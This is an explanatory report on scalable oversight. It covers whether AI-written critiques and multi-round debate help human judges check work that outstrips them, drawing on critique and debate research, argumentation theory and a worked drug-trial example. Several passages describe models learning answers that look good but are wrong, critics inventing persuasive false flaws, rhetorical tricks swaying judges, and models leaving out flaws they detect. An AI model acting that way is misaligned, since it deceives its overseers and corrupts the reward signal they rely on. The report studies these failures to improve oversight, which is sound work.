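# Why AI critiques can fail as oversight when the critic outstrips the judge, and whether debate repairs it

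## How AI critiques are used to check AI answers

An AI critique is a statement by an AI model that identifies a specific flaw in AI output, such as a bug in a program, a false sentence in a summary, or an invalid step in a proof. Developers of language models use critiques to help people judge work they could not easily judge alone. The practice is part of scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks where the output is hard to evaluate. A single critique is about the simplest tool in the field. Debate is more elaborate, with two models arguing in turn over an answer and only one able to win the verdict.

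In this report, the answer is the output being checked, together with any reasoning the model gives for it. Its central claim is the conclusion that must be true for the answer to count as correct. The proposer is the model that gives the answer and may later defend it. The critic is the model that writes critiques. The judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether the answer is accepted or rewarded. The proposer and critic can be copies of the same model.

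### Training on judgements

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. That alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further, using methods that depend on how they can tell good output from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, describes the options. Where a program can verify the output, the result can serve directly as the reward. Most tasks can't be checked this way. People can instead write examples for the model to imitate, but good examples are expensive, and an example doesn't show which of two responses is better. Rating the model's output is quicker and cheaper.

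Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such ratings. Raters compare responses from the model, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what a rater would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. AI models can also supply part of the judgement. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises responses according to a written list of rules, and developers train on the results.

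In either version, training rewards whatever the judge endorses. This is harmless as long as the judge can tell a sound answer from a flawed one. Once the judge starts to miss flaws, a flawed answer gets as much reward as a sound one, and more if it reads more smoothly or sounds more confident. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues warned in the OpenAI paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that a model whose evaluator does not check carefully may learn to give solutions that look good but are systematically wrong, in ways that exploit the evaluator's biases. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model planning to deceive, because training keeps rewarding the flawed answers that the judge misses.

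A mild version of this effect is that reward models often favour longer responses, whether or not they are better. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters value informative responses, which tend to be long, and that the reward model may learn to favour the length instead of the information. Raters who are tired or cannot follow the content may also assume that longer is better, which strengthens the pattern that training then exploits. Length is easier to notice than an error in the middle of a long technical argument. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a summary of the Saunders paper for general readers, gives the examples of a large codebase and a long essay, where people cannot be expected to catch every bug or factual error.

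### What the critic adds

Shah and colleagues give the example of a company that trains an AI model to write long and complex legal contracts. To rate a contract of several thousand pages, someone has to decide whether it achieves what the client asked for. Even expert lawyers would need so long to check this that rating a single contract would be prohibitively expensive, and RLHF requires a great many ratings. A second model, trained to find flaws in contracts, could do the searching and point to a few lines. A person could then read those lines and quickly judge whether they defeat the client's purpose.

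Saunders and colleagues state openly that using AI critiques to check AI answers depends on the assistance being simpler to evaluate than the original task. Their example is that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. They and the DeepMind researchers both draw a comparison with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Some problems seem hard to solve although a proposed solution is easy to check, and the hope is that AI output is similar, with the critic doing the hard part and the judge the easy part. Shah and colleagues worry that some AI output may instead be, for people, like the problems in complexity theory whose solutions nobody knows how to check quickly.

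Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose a few artificial tasks in which the assumption clearly holds. One is adding two six-digit numbers. A critique identifies a wrong digit in the answer and gives the correct value, so the judge has to check only that position. Another task is finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a logical formula made of many short clauses. The search can take a long time, but a critique only has to identify one clause that the proposed values fail to satisfy, and anyone can confirm that by reading the clause.

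These tasks have two features that contracts may lack. The flaw is in one place, so the judge can ignore the rest of the answer, and any confirmed flaw makes the whole answer wrong, as one wrong digit does in a sum. A flaw in a contract may arise from a definition near the beginning interacting with an exception two thousand pages later and with the law of the country where the parties will sue. The critic can still quote a few lines, but those lines don't contain the evidence. A flaw may also be real but trivial, such as a clumsy clause that would never matter to the client, so the judge can confirm the critique and still not know whether the contract serves its purpose.

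When a judge confirms a flaw that a critic reported, the judge learns something about the answer, however good or bad the critic is. But when the critic reports no flaws, that is evidence for the answer only to the extent that the critic would have found and reported a flaw if there were one.

### The critic needs supervision too

A critic does not arrive reliable. Somebody has to train it, and the training meets the same difficulty as before, one level down. Saunders and colleagues began with people who wrote critiques of summaries, and fine-tuned a language model to imitate them. They then showed people the model's own critiques and asked for a yes-or-no label: is this critique valid and helpful? The model learned to predict that label as well. From its prediction the researchers computed a helpfulness score,

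Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]),

where Pr[Yes] is the probability the model assigns to the label "Yes" and Pr[No] the probability it assigns to "No". A score near 1 means that, by the model's estimate, a human labeller would approve of the critique. Developers can use such a score to pick the best of several critiques. What it estimates, though, is a person's approval. If labellers tend to approve of some kind of mistaken critique, a model that predicts them well will give that kind of critique a high score.

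For the artificial tasks, the researchers avoided this problem by writing programs that determine whether a critique is right. No such program can be written for summaries, or for most of the work where people would want a critic. Later systems have relied more on the judge's approval. Shah and colleagues report that in 2024 McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train critics to catch bugs in model-written code, rewarding critiques that scored well on human ratings. Both projects found that critiques helped people notice flaws. But the DeepMind researchers point out that raters may be unable to tell whether a critique is accurate, and that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation along with the conclusion may come to defer to the AI every time, in which case the human verdict adds nothing.

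When a proposer is too capable for a human judge to check, a useful critic is likely to be too capable as well, because a much weaker critic would miss the flaws that matter in the proposer's answers. In the OpenAI experiments, one model played both roles so that the critic would have access to whatever the proposer had learned.

### Three ways a critic can outstrip its judge

A critique can fail as oversight when the critic names a true flaw that the judge cannot verify. For example, the critic may correctly point out that a contract fails under a doctrine of foreign law, but the judge cannot tell whether the doctrine exists or applies. A cautious judge sets the critique aside and accepts a bad contract. The effect on training may be worse than the single mistake, because the critic gets no reward for its most valuable critique. Over many rounds, such a judge teaches the critic to report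 flaws that are easy to show, whether or not they matter.

A critic can also name a false flaw that the judge accepts, without intending to deceive. Saunders and colleagues note that their critique task requires the model to produce a critique even when the answer is perfect, so they use separate scores to decide whether to request a critique and whether to trust it. When a fluent objection persuades the judge to reject a correct answer, the proposer loses its reward and the critic earns one. If that happens often, training favours inventing whatever flaws the judge finds convincing.

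A real flaw and a false one can look identical to a judge who lacks the expertise to test the critic's confident, technical objections. Deciding in advance how far to trust the critic doesn't solve this, and only a way to tell the two apart would help. If the judge trusts the critic more, they accept more false flaws, and if they trust it less, they reject more real ones.

The remaining possibility is that the critic detects a flaw but cannot put it into words. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by comparing how well a model discriminates (tells flawed answers from good ones) with how well it critiques them. According to OpenAI's summary, the models were better at discriminating than at critiquing their own answers, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. The researchers took this to indicate that models have relevant knowledge they cannot or do not articulate. That reading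 is plausible but perhaps a little generous to the models, since a model can correctly label an answer "flawed" without locating any particular flaw, for example because the answer resembles other bad answers in many small ways. Shah and colleagues allow for reasons of this kind, which rest on statistical patterns in a large dataset or on concepts with no short description in ordinary language. On either reading, the model has internal evidence that the answer is flawed, but the judge has no critique to weigh.

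These measurements date from 2022 and come from an easy setting. OpenAI said that its models were not more capable than people at the task, and that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Four years later, AI produces some work that very few people can evaluate in any amount of time.

### The OpenAI mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems in fields including geometry, algebra and computer science. The accompanying announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributed the results to an internal model and said that each took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*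 (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended.

A critique could report a sign error in one line, and a competent reader might confirm it in minutes. Judging whether the error matters is harder, because mathematicians correct many wrong signs without any damage to the result. To see that this one invalidated an argument, and two further papers with it, a judge has to understand the sign's role in the argument. The contract example leaves out this step of judging whether the central claim still holds, which may require most of the paper.

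Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn. This could be because nearly all of them are correct, or because few people have been able to check them closely yet.

A large share of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, so nobody has to rely on such guesses for them. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which people or AI models write a theorem and its proof as code, and a computer checks every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, reports that around 45% of OpenAI's papers have Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers included any Lean code.

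If Lean has checked a proof, a critic's objection to one of its steps fails, and no judge needs to weigh it. A smaller dispute remains over the statement, because Lean checks the theorem as written in code, and someone must confirm that the code matches the theorem in the paper. For example, Xena gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, and the statement is false. An expert sees this at once, but other statements are far harder to read. A recent formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library just to state the conjecture.

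Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in the OpenAI release, Xena counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and notes that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the same paper. The computer has checked only the corollary, so anyone who doubts the conjecture still has to read the argument or find someone who can.

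About 400 of the manuscripts came with no code, and a critic's objections to those go to a human reader or another model. The same is true for contracts, policy advice and most of what people ask of AI systems, where no language like Lean lets a computer check the central claim. In these cases, the value of a critique depends on whether the judge can tell that it is right and serious enough to justify rejecting the answer.

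## How a critique, or a reply to it, can mislead the judge

A judge can confirm a flaw, such as the wrong sign in the OpenAI manuscripts, and still not know what verdict to give. Before rejecting an answer because of a critique, the judge needs to know whether the critique is true, bears on the central claim, and is enough to overturn that claim. A counter-critique is a critique of the critique, and it restores the answer if the judge accepts it. It too may be false, irrelevant, or too weak to refute the critique.

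### Truth, relevance and sufficiency

Disputes are hardest to judge when the judge lacks the expertise to follow them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the OpenAI paper that proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, describes a hypothetical argument between two models over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One model claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge doesn't know what most of these words mean, so at this point neither the critique nor the reply is of any use to them, although one of the two is correct.

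In a study by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw critiques written by a model found fault with 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people without help. The critiques may have exposed real flaws, or people may have accepted invalid objections. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell which from the counts, so they added a check. Some of the summaries had been written by people to mislead deliberately, and these writers judged whether critiques of their own summaries were valid. They approved 71% of the critiques from people with AI help and 73% of those from people without it. AI help therefore did little or no harm to accuracy, though more than a quarter of the critiques in each group failed the check. The check also required someone who already knew where the flaw was, and a judge in real use has no such person to ask.

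A critique can also be true without bearing on the central claim. The people in this experiment graded each critique from minor to critical, and AI help added some serious critiques but more minor ones. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions. A summary can leave out a detail and still be right about everything that matters, so a judge who only counts confirmed flaws may mark down a good summary with four small omissions and pass one whose main statement is false.

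Even a relevant flaw may not refute the central claim, which may have other support. In a debate as Irving and colleagues describe it, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several. This is reasonable when the answer is a chain in which every step is necessary, but less so when it combines several pieces of weak evidence, since the claim may still hold if one of them fails. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated it. They add that this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

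The problem also arises in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a judge rule on whether a final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. They note that a judge who spots a flawed step may then have to work out the correct answer independently, which is the work the critic was supposed to spare the judge.

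### Attacking a claim and attacking its support

Philosophers who study defeasible reasoning draw a distinction that helps explain why true critiques so often fall short. In this kind of reasoning, you may have to give up a justified conclusion when you learn something new, even though nothing is wrong with the premises. For example, if a wall looks grey, you have a good reason to believe it is grey. If you then learn that the light is very dim, you should be less sure, although the wall still looks grey.

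Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls such information a defeater and distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the premises don't support the conclusion, which may still be true. In Pollock's example, someone has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells them that not all swans are white, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, whom they regard as very reliable, tells them that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's testimony but gives no reason to think he is wrong about swans, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

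The three steps match an answer, a critique and a counter-critique. Pollock concludes that Simon's argument "should reinstate the first argument", and on the information available this seems right. Someone who has seen only white swans, and whose one contrary witness proved unreliable, is justified in believing again that all swans are white. But that belief is false, because there are black swans in Australia, as Pollock mentions earlier.

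A critique that identifies a wrong digit in a sum rebuts the answer by showing that it is false. Critiques of ordinary work often only undercut the answer's justification, by pointing out a missing step, an unreliable source or a biased sample. A judge who treats these critiques as rebuttals will reject correct answers that are poorly justified, while one who ignores anything short of a rebuttal will accept answers that nobody has given a good reason to believe.

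Part of the problem is that a judge who must accept or reject an answer can't suspend judgment when the evidence conflicts. Pollock describes a person in a windowless room who hears from one reliable witness that it is raining and from another that it is not. Pollock says that, with no other evidence, the person should believe neither. The developers can let the judge report a probability instead of a verdict, but they still have to decide how much reward a doubtful answer should earn.

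### When a defeated critique restores the answer

Argumentation theory, a field shared by logic and computer science, has a formal account of how a claim recovers from an attack. It starts with Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which aims to make precise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best." Dung imagines two people whose countries are at war and who disagree about which government is blocking negotiations. One complains that the other's government does not recognise theirs. The other makes the same complaint, and neither has won yet. The first then adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, Dung writes, the first speaker has the last word and has argued successfully.

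Dung represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which attack which. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some argument in S attacks that attacker. Here, the critique B attacks the answer A, and the counter-critique C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so a rational judge accepts it and therefore rejects B. B was the only attacker of A, so the judge accepts A again. Theorists call this reinstatement.

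If a fourth argument, D, attacks C, the judge accepts D and rejects C, which leaves B standing and A defeated. In any chain where each message attacks the one before it, the last message survives because nothing follows it. The answer stands if an even number of messages come after it and falls if the number is odd. Whoever sets the length of the exchange in advance therefore chooses the winner, provided that each side can always produce an attack that the judge accepts.

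Dung's theory determines which positions a reasoner can defend, given the arguments presented. It uses only the attacks between arguments, not their content, and it still gives a result if the decisive argument is missing. These limits are not defects, because the theory was not proposed as a test of truth.

People behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010), Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues gave participants short everyday arguments. One was that Mary does not limit her phone usage, so she has a large phone bill. The attack was that Mary has a speech disorder, so she does limit her usage, and the defence was that Mary is a singer, so she does not have a speech disorder. Participants' confidence in the first conclusion fell after the attack and only partly recovered after the defence.

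Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the experiment with more people and got the same pattern. On a seven-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true", 103 participants gave the conclusion an average of 5.61 when they saw the argument alone and 5.21 once they had also seen the attack and the defence. Showing all three arguments at once led to similar ratings. Ratings may have stayed lower after the defence because people trust an argument less once anyone has attacked it, or because one objection prompts them to think of others that the defence doesn't address. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation. They also warn against inferring how people should weigh arguments from how they do.

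Some remaining doubt is sensible, then, but a drop of 0.4 points is small. These arguments were also easy to follow. If judges respond to technical disputes in the same way, a counter-critique will restore most of the confidence the critique took away, whether or not that confidence is justified.

### A trial with missing patients

An invented medical trial shows how this can go wrong even when both models are honest. A proposer reports on a drug that researchers gave to 1,000 patients. The researchers were able to follow 900 of them to the end, and 72 of those died, which is 8%. Of 1,000 controls, who did not take the drug, the researchers followed 980, and 98 died, which is 10%. The proposer's central claim is that the drug cuts deaths by a fifth. (With these numbers, a real trial could not exclude chance as the explanation. The example sets this aside and treats the claim as one about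 these 2,000 people.)

The critic objects that 100 treated patients dropped out, but only 20 controls did. The proposer replies by assuming that the dropouts in each group died at that group's average rate. That adds 8 deaths among the treated patients and 2 among the controls, for totals of 80 and 100 in groups of 1,000. The rates are again 8% and 10%, so the answer still appears to be correct.

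Then someone consults a death registry, which lists 40 of the treated dropouts and 2 of the control dropouts. The true totals are 112 deaths among the treated patients and 100 among the controls, so the treated patients died slightly more often and the answer is wrong. If the registry had listed 8 treated dropouts and 2 control dropouts, the proposer's estimate would have been exactly right.

| Stage | Deaths, treated | Deaths, controls | The answer |
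|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 72 of 900 (8.0%) | 98 of 980 (10.0%) | Stands |
| Critique | Unknown for 100 patients | Unknown for 20 patients | In doubt |
| Counter-critique | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%), estimated | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%), estimated | Stands again |
| Registry lists 40 and 2 | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | Wrong |
| Registry lists 8 and 2 | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | Right |

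The critique is true and bears directly on the central claim. In Pollock's terms it undercuts the claim, because it gives a reason to distrust the comparison but no reason to think that the drug fails. Whether it is sufficient depends on how many of the missing patients died, which the critic hasn't said. If 2 of the missing controls died, the drug's advantage disappears if at least 28 of the missing treated patients died. A death rate of 28% is far above the 8% among those who stayed, but it is quite possible if people left the trial because the drug was making them ill. If they left because they had moved house, 8% is a fair guess for their death rate.

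The counter-critique's calculation was bound to reproduce the original result, because giving missing people the average of their group leaves that average unchanged, whatever the figures are. It assumes that the people who left were like those who stayed, which is what the critic had challenged. A judge with some training in statistics would notice this. Another judge might reasonably take the reply for a new calculation that answers the critique, since it accounts for the dropouts numerically and shows its working.

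But even the trained judge can't tell whether the answer is right. The first three messages are identical in both versions of the story, so any rule for reaching a verdict from them gives the same verdict in both, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. A careful judge can still work out the range of death rates consistent with the messages. If every missing treated patient survived and every missing control died, the death rates would be 7.2% and 11.8%. In the opposite case they would be 17.2% and 9.8%. The correct response is that the claim is unproven, but an accept-or-reject verdict doesn't allow that response.

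If the exchange always ends after the critique, a judge who goes with the last message rejects the answer. That is correct if the registry would have listed 40 and 2, but a mistake if it would have listed 8 and 2. If the exchange always ends after the counter-critique, the same judge accepts the answer, which is a mistake in the first case and correct in the second. Neither model has to lie for this to happen. The proposer may believe that the dropouts were typical, and the critic may have no more access to the registry than the judge.

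### How much an accepted critique should count

The trial is a single case. Over many answers, the value of a critique depends on how often the judge accepts critiques of wrong answers compared with critiques of right ones. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, a the rate at which the judge accepts critiques of wrong answers, and b the rate at which they accept critiques of right answers. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause in the light of the evidence, the chance that an answer is wrong once the judge has accepted a critique of it is

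w·a / (w·a + (1 − w)·b).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the judge accepts critiques of 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The judge then accepts 400 critiques of wrong answers and 100 of right answers, so an answer has an 80% chance of being wrong if the judge accepts a critique of it. If a more persuasive critic gets the judge to accept critiques of 95% of the wrong answers and 85% of the right ones, the judge accepts 475 and 425. That chance then falls to about 53%, only slightly above the 50% the judge could have assumed before reading anything.

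The persuasive critic catches 475 wrong answers instead of 400, so a developer who tests critics only on answers with known flaws would prefer it. But the number of right answers mistakenly rejected rises from 100 to 425, which that test would not show because it includes no right answers.

Style could raise both rates together. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave rhetorical tricks such as padding and needless jargon to both correct and incorrect sides, and found that the tricks moved human judges' verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

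The same arithmetic applies to replies. The first critic's critiques led the judge to reject 400 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Suppose the proposer replies to each of these critiques, and the judge finds 60% of the replies convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. If the judge restores an answer whenever the reply is convincing, 240 wrong answers and 60 right ones come back. The judge's mistakes nearly double, from 200 (100 wrong answers accepted and 100 right ones rejected) to 380 (340 wrong answers accepted and 40 right ones rejected).

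A judge who followed Bayes' rule would avoid this, because a reply that is equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong is no evidence, and the chance of error would stay at 80%. The damage occurs when the judge responds to a convincing reply by accepting the answer again, as if the critique had never been made. With this first critic, replies reduce mistakes only if they restore right answers at more than four times the rate at which they restore wrong ones. With the more persuasive critic, who led the judge to reject 475 wrong answers and 425 right ones, a ratio of about 1.12 is enough. A round of replies therefore helps most when the judge has been accepting critiques almost indiscriminately, and can easily do harm when the critiques were already informative.

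### From critiques of critiques to debate

The usual argument for debate begins with the judge's difficulty in telling whether a critique is accurate. Shah and colleagues propose helping the judge by having an AI critique the critique, and they call debate the "natural extension" of this step.

The idea goes back to the 2018 OpenAI paper, which argues that the flaws a critic reports could have flaws of their own, which could also have flaws. Complexity theory has a formal version of this hierarchy, and debate is its limit. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) similarly compares debate to the fixed point of a process in which a model critiques its answer, then critiques the critiques, and so on.

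Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. After each message the traveller, who is the judge, might feel sure of the answer and be wrong, because they haven't yet thought of the next consideration. Irving and colleagues would therefore end the debate when the debater who is behind resigns, no longer believing another statement could change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide.

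The trial supports part of this argument by showing that stopping at a fixed round can favour the last speaker. A proposer who knows nobody will answer the counter-critique can base it on an assumption that a reply would refute. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, debates could always continue for another round, and the paper argues that this kept the debaters under constant pressure not to lie.

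Speaking last may also help a debater simply by biasing the judge. Earlier evidence suggested that taking turns can bias a judge towards the second speaker, so Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had both debaters write their arguments for each round at the same time. Simultaneous turns deal with this bias, but neither debater can answer the claims the other makes in the final round.

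The trial does not prove that more rounds lead to the truth. The registry settled the dispute because it contained the missing deaths, and the judge could add them up without help. Without a registry, the critic could argue that people who leave trials are often sicker than those who stay, the proposer could answer that these patients had mostly moved away, and the two could continue for ten more rounds without producing another fact the judge could check. Shah and colleagues say that debate's success depends on refuting a lie being easier than avoiding being caught in one, which they treat as an open question. They also list as unsolved the problem of arguments with a false step that neither debater can find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on code and logic problems, removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge's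 performance.

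## The case for relying on one critique

The case for stopping at one critique is that finding the flaw is the hard part, and that is done once the critic has pointed it out. If the first critique already gives the judge most of the useful evidence, that would explain why removing rebuttals made no measurable difference in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Each extra round of argument also takes time and gives both sides another chance to mislead the judge, so developers should have a good reason for adding one.

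*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called /safedir. Its code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". A critic objected that someone could get around this with a similarly named directory. The judge can confirm the objection without reading the rest of the program, by imagining a file in a directory called /safedir-old, which would pass the check despite being outside /safedir. No honest reply from the proposer could show that the check is secure.

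Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call evidence of this kind a "witness". A witness certifies an error, and a judge can verify it from a local excerpt of the answer. Someone who could never check a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether one step follows from the previous one. They call a domain witness-admitting if incorrect answers in it have witnesses. If the judge never accepts an invalid witness, then an accepted witness proves that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one shows only that the critics who examined the answer didn't convince the judge of an error.

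A critique can also teach people something none of them knew. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. If developers train a model on human labels of secure and insecure code, it won't learn to avoid the vulnerability, because the labellers will have marked the vulnerable code as secure. A critic might still describe it, provided the critic can predict that a person could verify the description.

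### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran the founding experiment at OpenAI in 2022. Labellers received a passage of up to about 3,000 words, a question about one aspect of it (such as a story's setting), and a short summary answering the question. They had to write as many critiques of the summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Half worked alone. The others saw up to eight critiques from the researchers' best model, ranked by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click.

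The model wrote some of the summaries. A labeller wrote honest ones, along with misleading versions that each contained a serious flaw meant to be hard to detect.

Labellers with AI help found about 50% more critiques and took hardly any longer. The misleading summaries helped to show whether these critiques identified real flaws, because the summaries' writers knew which flaws they had planted and could check whether other people found them.

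Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. Those with help also submitted more critiques, and almost as large a share of them was valid. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. The increase in both is worthwhile if someone later weighs each critique, but less so if a single accepted critique is enough to reject an answer.

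Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The totals don't show whether the critic didn't mention those flaws or the labellers ignored critiques that mentioned them.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to critique, but they were also better at critiquing those summaries. This was encouraging because the critic was keeping up with the proposer. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and they did not know whether it would continue if developers trained both roles with reinforcement learning.

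Finding flaws is also only part of a judge's work. The researchers had first tried using critiques to help people choose the better of two summaries, and measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement. The model's critiques produced small improvements that could have been noise, and the researchers dropped the experiment because it needed far more labelling.

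### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A judge who sees only critiques depends on the critic's ability to put flaws into words. Saunders and colleagues compared this ability with the model's ability to write good answers and to detect bad ones. They put all three on one scale using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to the same question and some method selects one. The better the method recognises quality, the better the selected answer.

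The researchers measured generation by the average quality of the model's answers with no selection. They measured discrimination by the quality of the answer that the model itself rated least likely to contain a flaw. For critiquing, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person rated how valid and severe the critique was, and the researchers measured the quality of the answer with the least damaging critique. In the main experiments, each selection was between two answers.

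One way to score the selected answer is by how often people prefer it to the model's first answer, counting a tie as half a win. With two answers, a perfect method would score 75%, because half the time it would select the first answer, which ties with itself (½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾). With N answers, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2N).

As with summaries, discrimination scored higher than critiquing on the logical formulas, but it scored lower on addition and reading comprehension. The researchers concluded that the gap depends on the task, and expected it to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

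A model can critique better than it can discriminate between right and wrong answers because a judge checks its critiques. A model that is unsure about a sum can guess that the third digit is wrong, and if the guess is false, the judge rejects it and no harm is done. The judge's check adds information that the model didn't have, which supports relying on a single critique wherever checking is easy.

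The gap becomes dangerous in training if it persists in the other direction, with the model able to detect flaws that the critic can't explain. Suppose developers reward a proposer whenever the judge accepts no critique of its answer. Such flaws then don't reduce the proposer's reward, so training will tend to favour answers that contain them.

Saunders and colleagues also tried a rough version of judging answers by their critiques alone. The model had to tell an honest summary from a misleading one of the same material, using its own estimate of how helpful the best critique of each was. Results improved as the model sampled more critiques, but seemed to level off below what it achieved by rating the summaries directly. This counts against the simplest form of the single-critique rule, though perhaps only weakly, since no person checked the critiques and the helpfulness estimate may have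 favoured trivial objections over severe ones.

Newer models still leave out some of what they detect. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested five models on inputs that contained errors. Their average error-detection score was 0.47 for their reasoning but 0.28 for their final replies, and 46% of the criticisms in the reasoning were missing from the reply. The test measured whether models volunteer criticism, so a critic explicitly asked for flaws might leave out less. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that a model could recover from mistakes researchers inserted into its reasoning and give the correct final answer without ever mentioning a mistake.

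### Bugs, invented bugs and nitpicks

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code, and trained their critic, CriticGPT, on human ratings. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. Without a known bug to refer to, raters often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those ratings did much worse in automated tests.

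CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code, even though they had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with bugs ChatGPT had made itself.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, they showed its critique to a second person, who found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, but it suggests that people had approved many answers whose flaws they could recognise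 with help.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist ("hallucinated bugs") and made nitpicks, complaints too small to be useful. In the /safedir example, it overstated the severity of several points, including that the function opened files only for reading. CriticGPT made these mistakes less often than ChatGPT, but both models made them much more often than people did. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers sometimes labelled answers wrongly after seeing a hallucinated bug.

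Catching more bugs and inventing more bugs went together. A critique that makes ten claims is more likely to include the real bug than one that makes two, and also more likely to include something false. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this trade-off. It repeatedly makes the critic quote a piece of the code and comment on it, collects 28 candidate critiques, and selects the one with the highest value of

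reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages,

where the reward model predicts human ratings and m is a number that the developers choose. A larger m favours longer critiques, which catch more and invent more. The researchers could trace the whole trade-off, but they did not know which point on it would be best for training a proposer.

Contractors who began with CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the model did. On naturally occurring bugs, these teams achieved a better trade-off between comprehensiveness and spurious complaints than the model could alone at any setting. They did this more by deleting the model's comments than by adding their own. This is good evidence for the division of labour behind the single critique, in which the critic searches for problems and the person rejects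 those that don't hold up.

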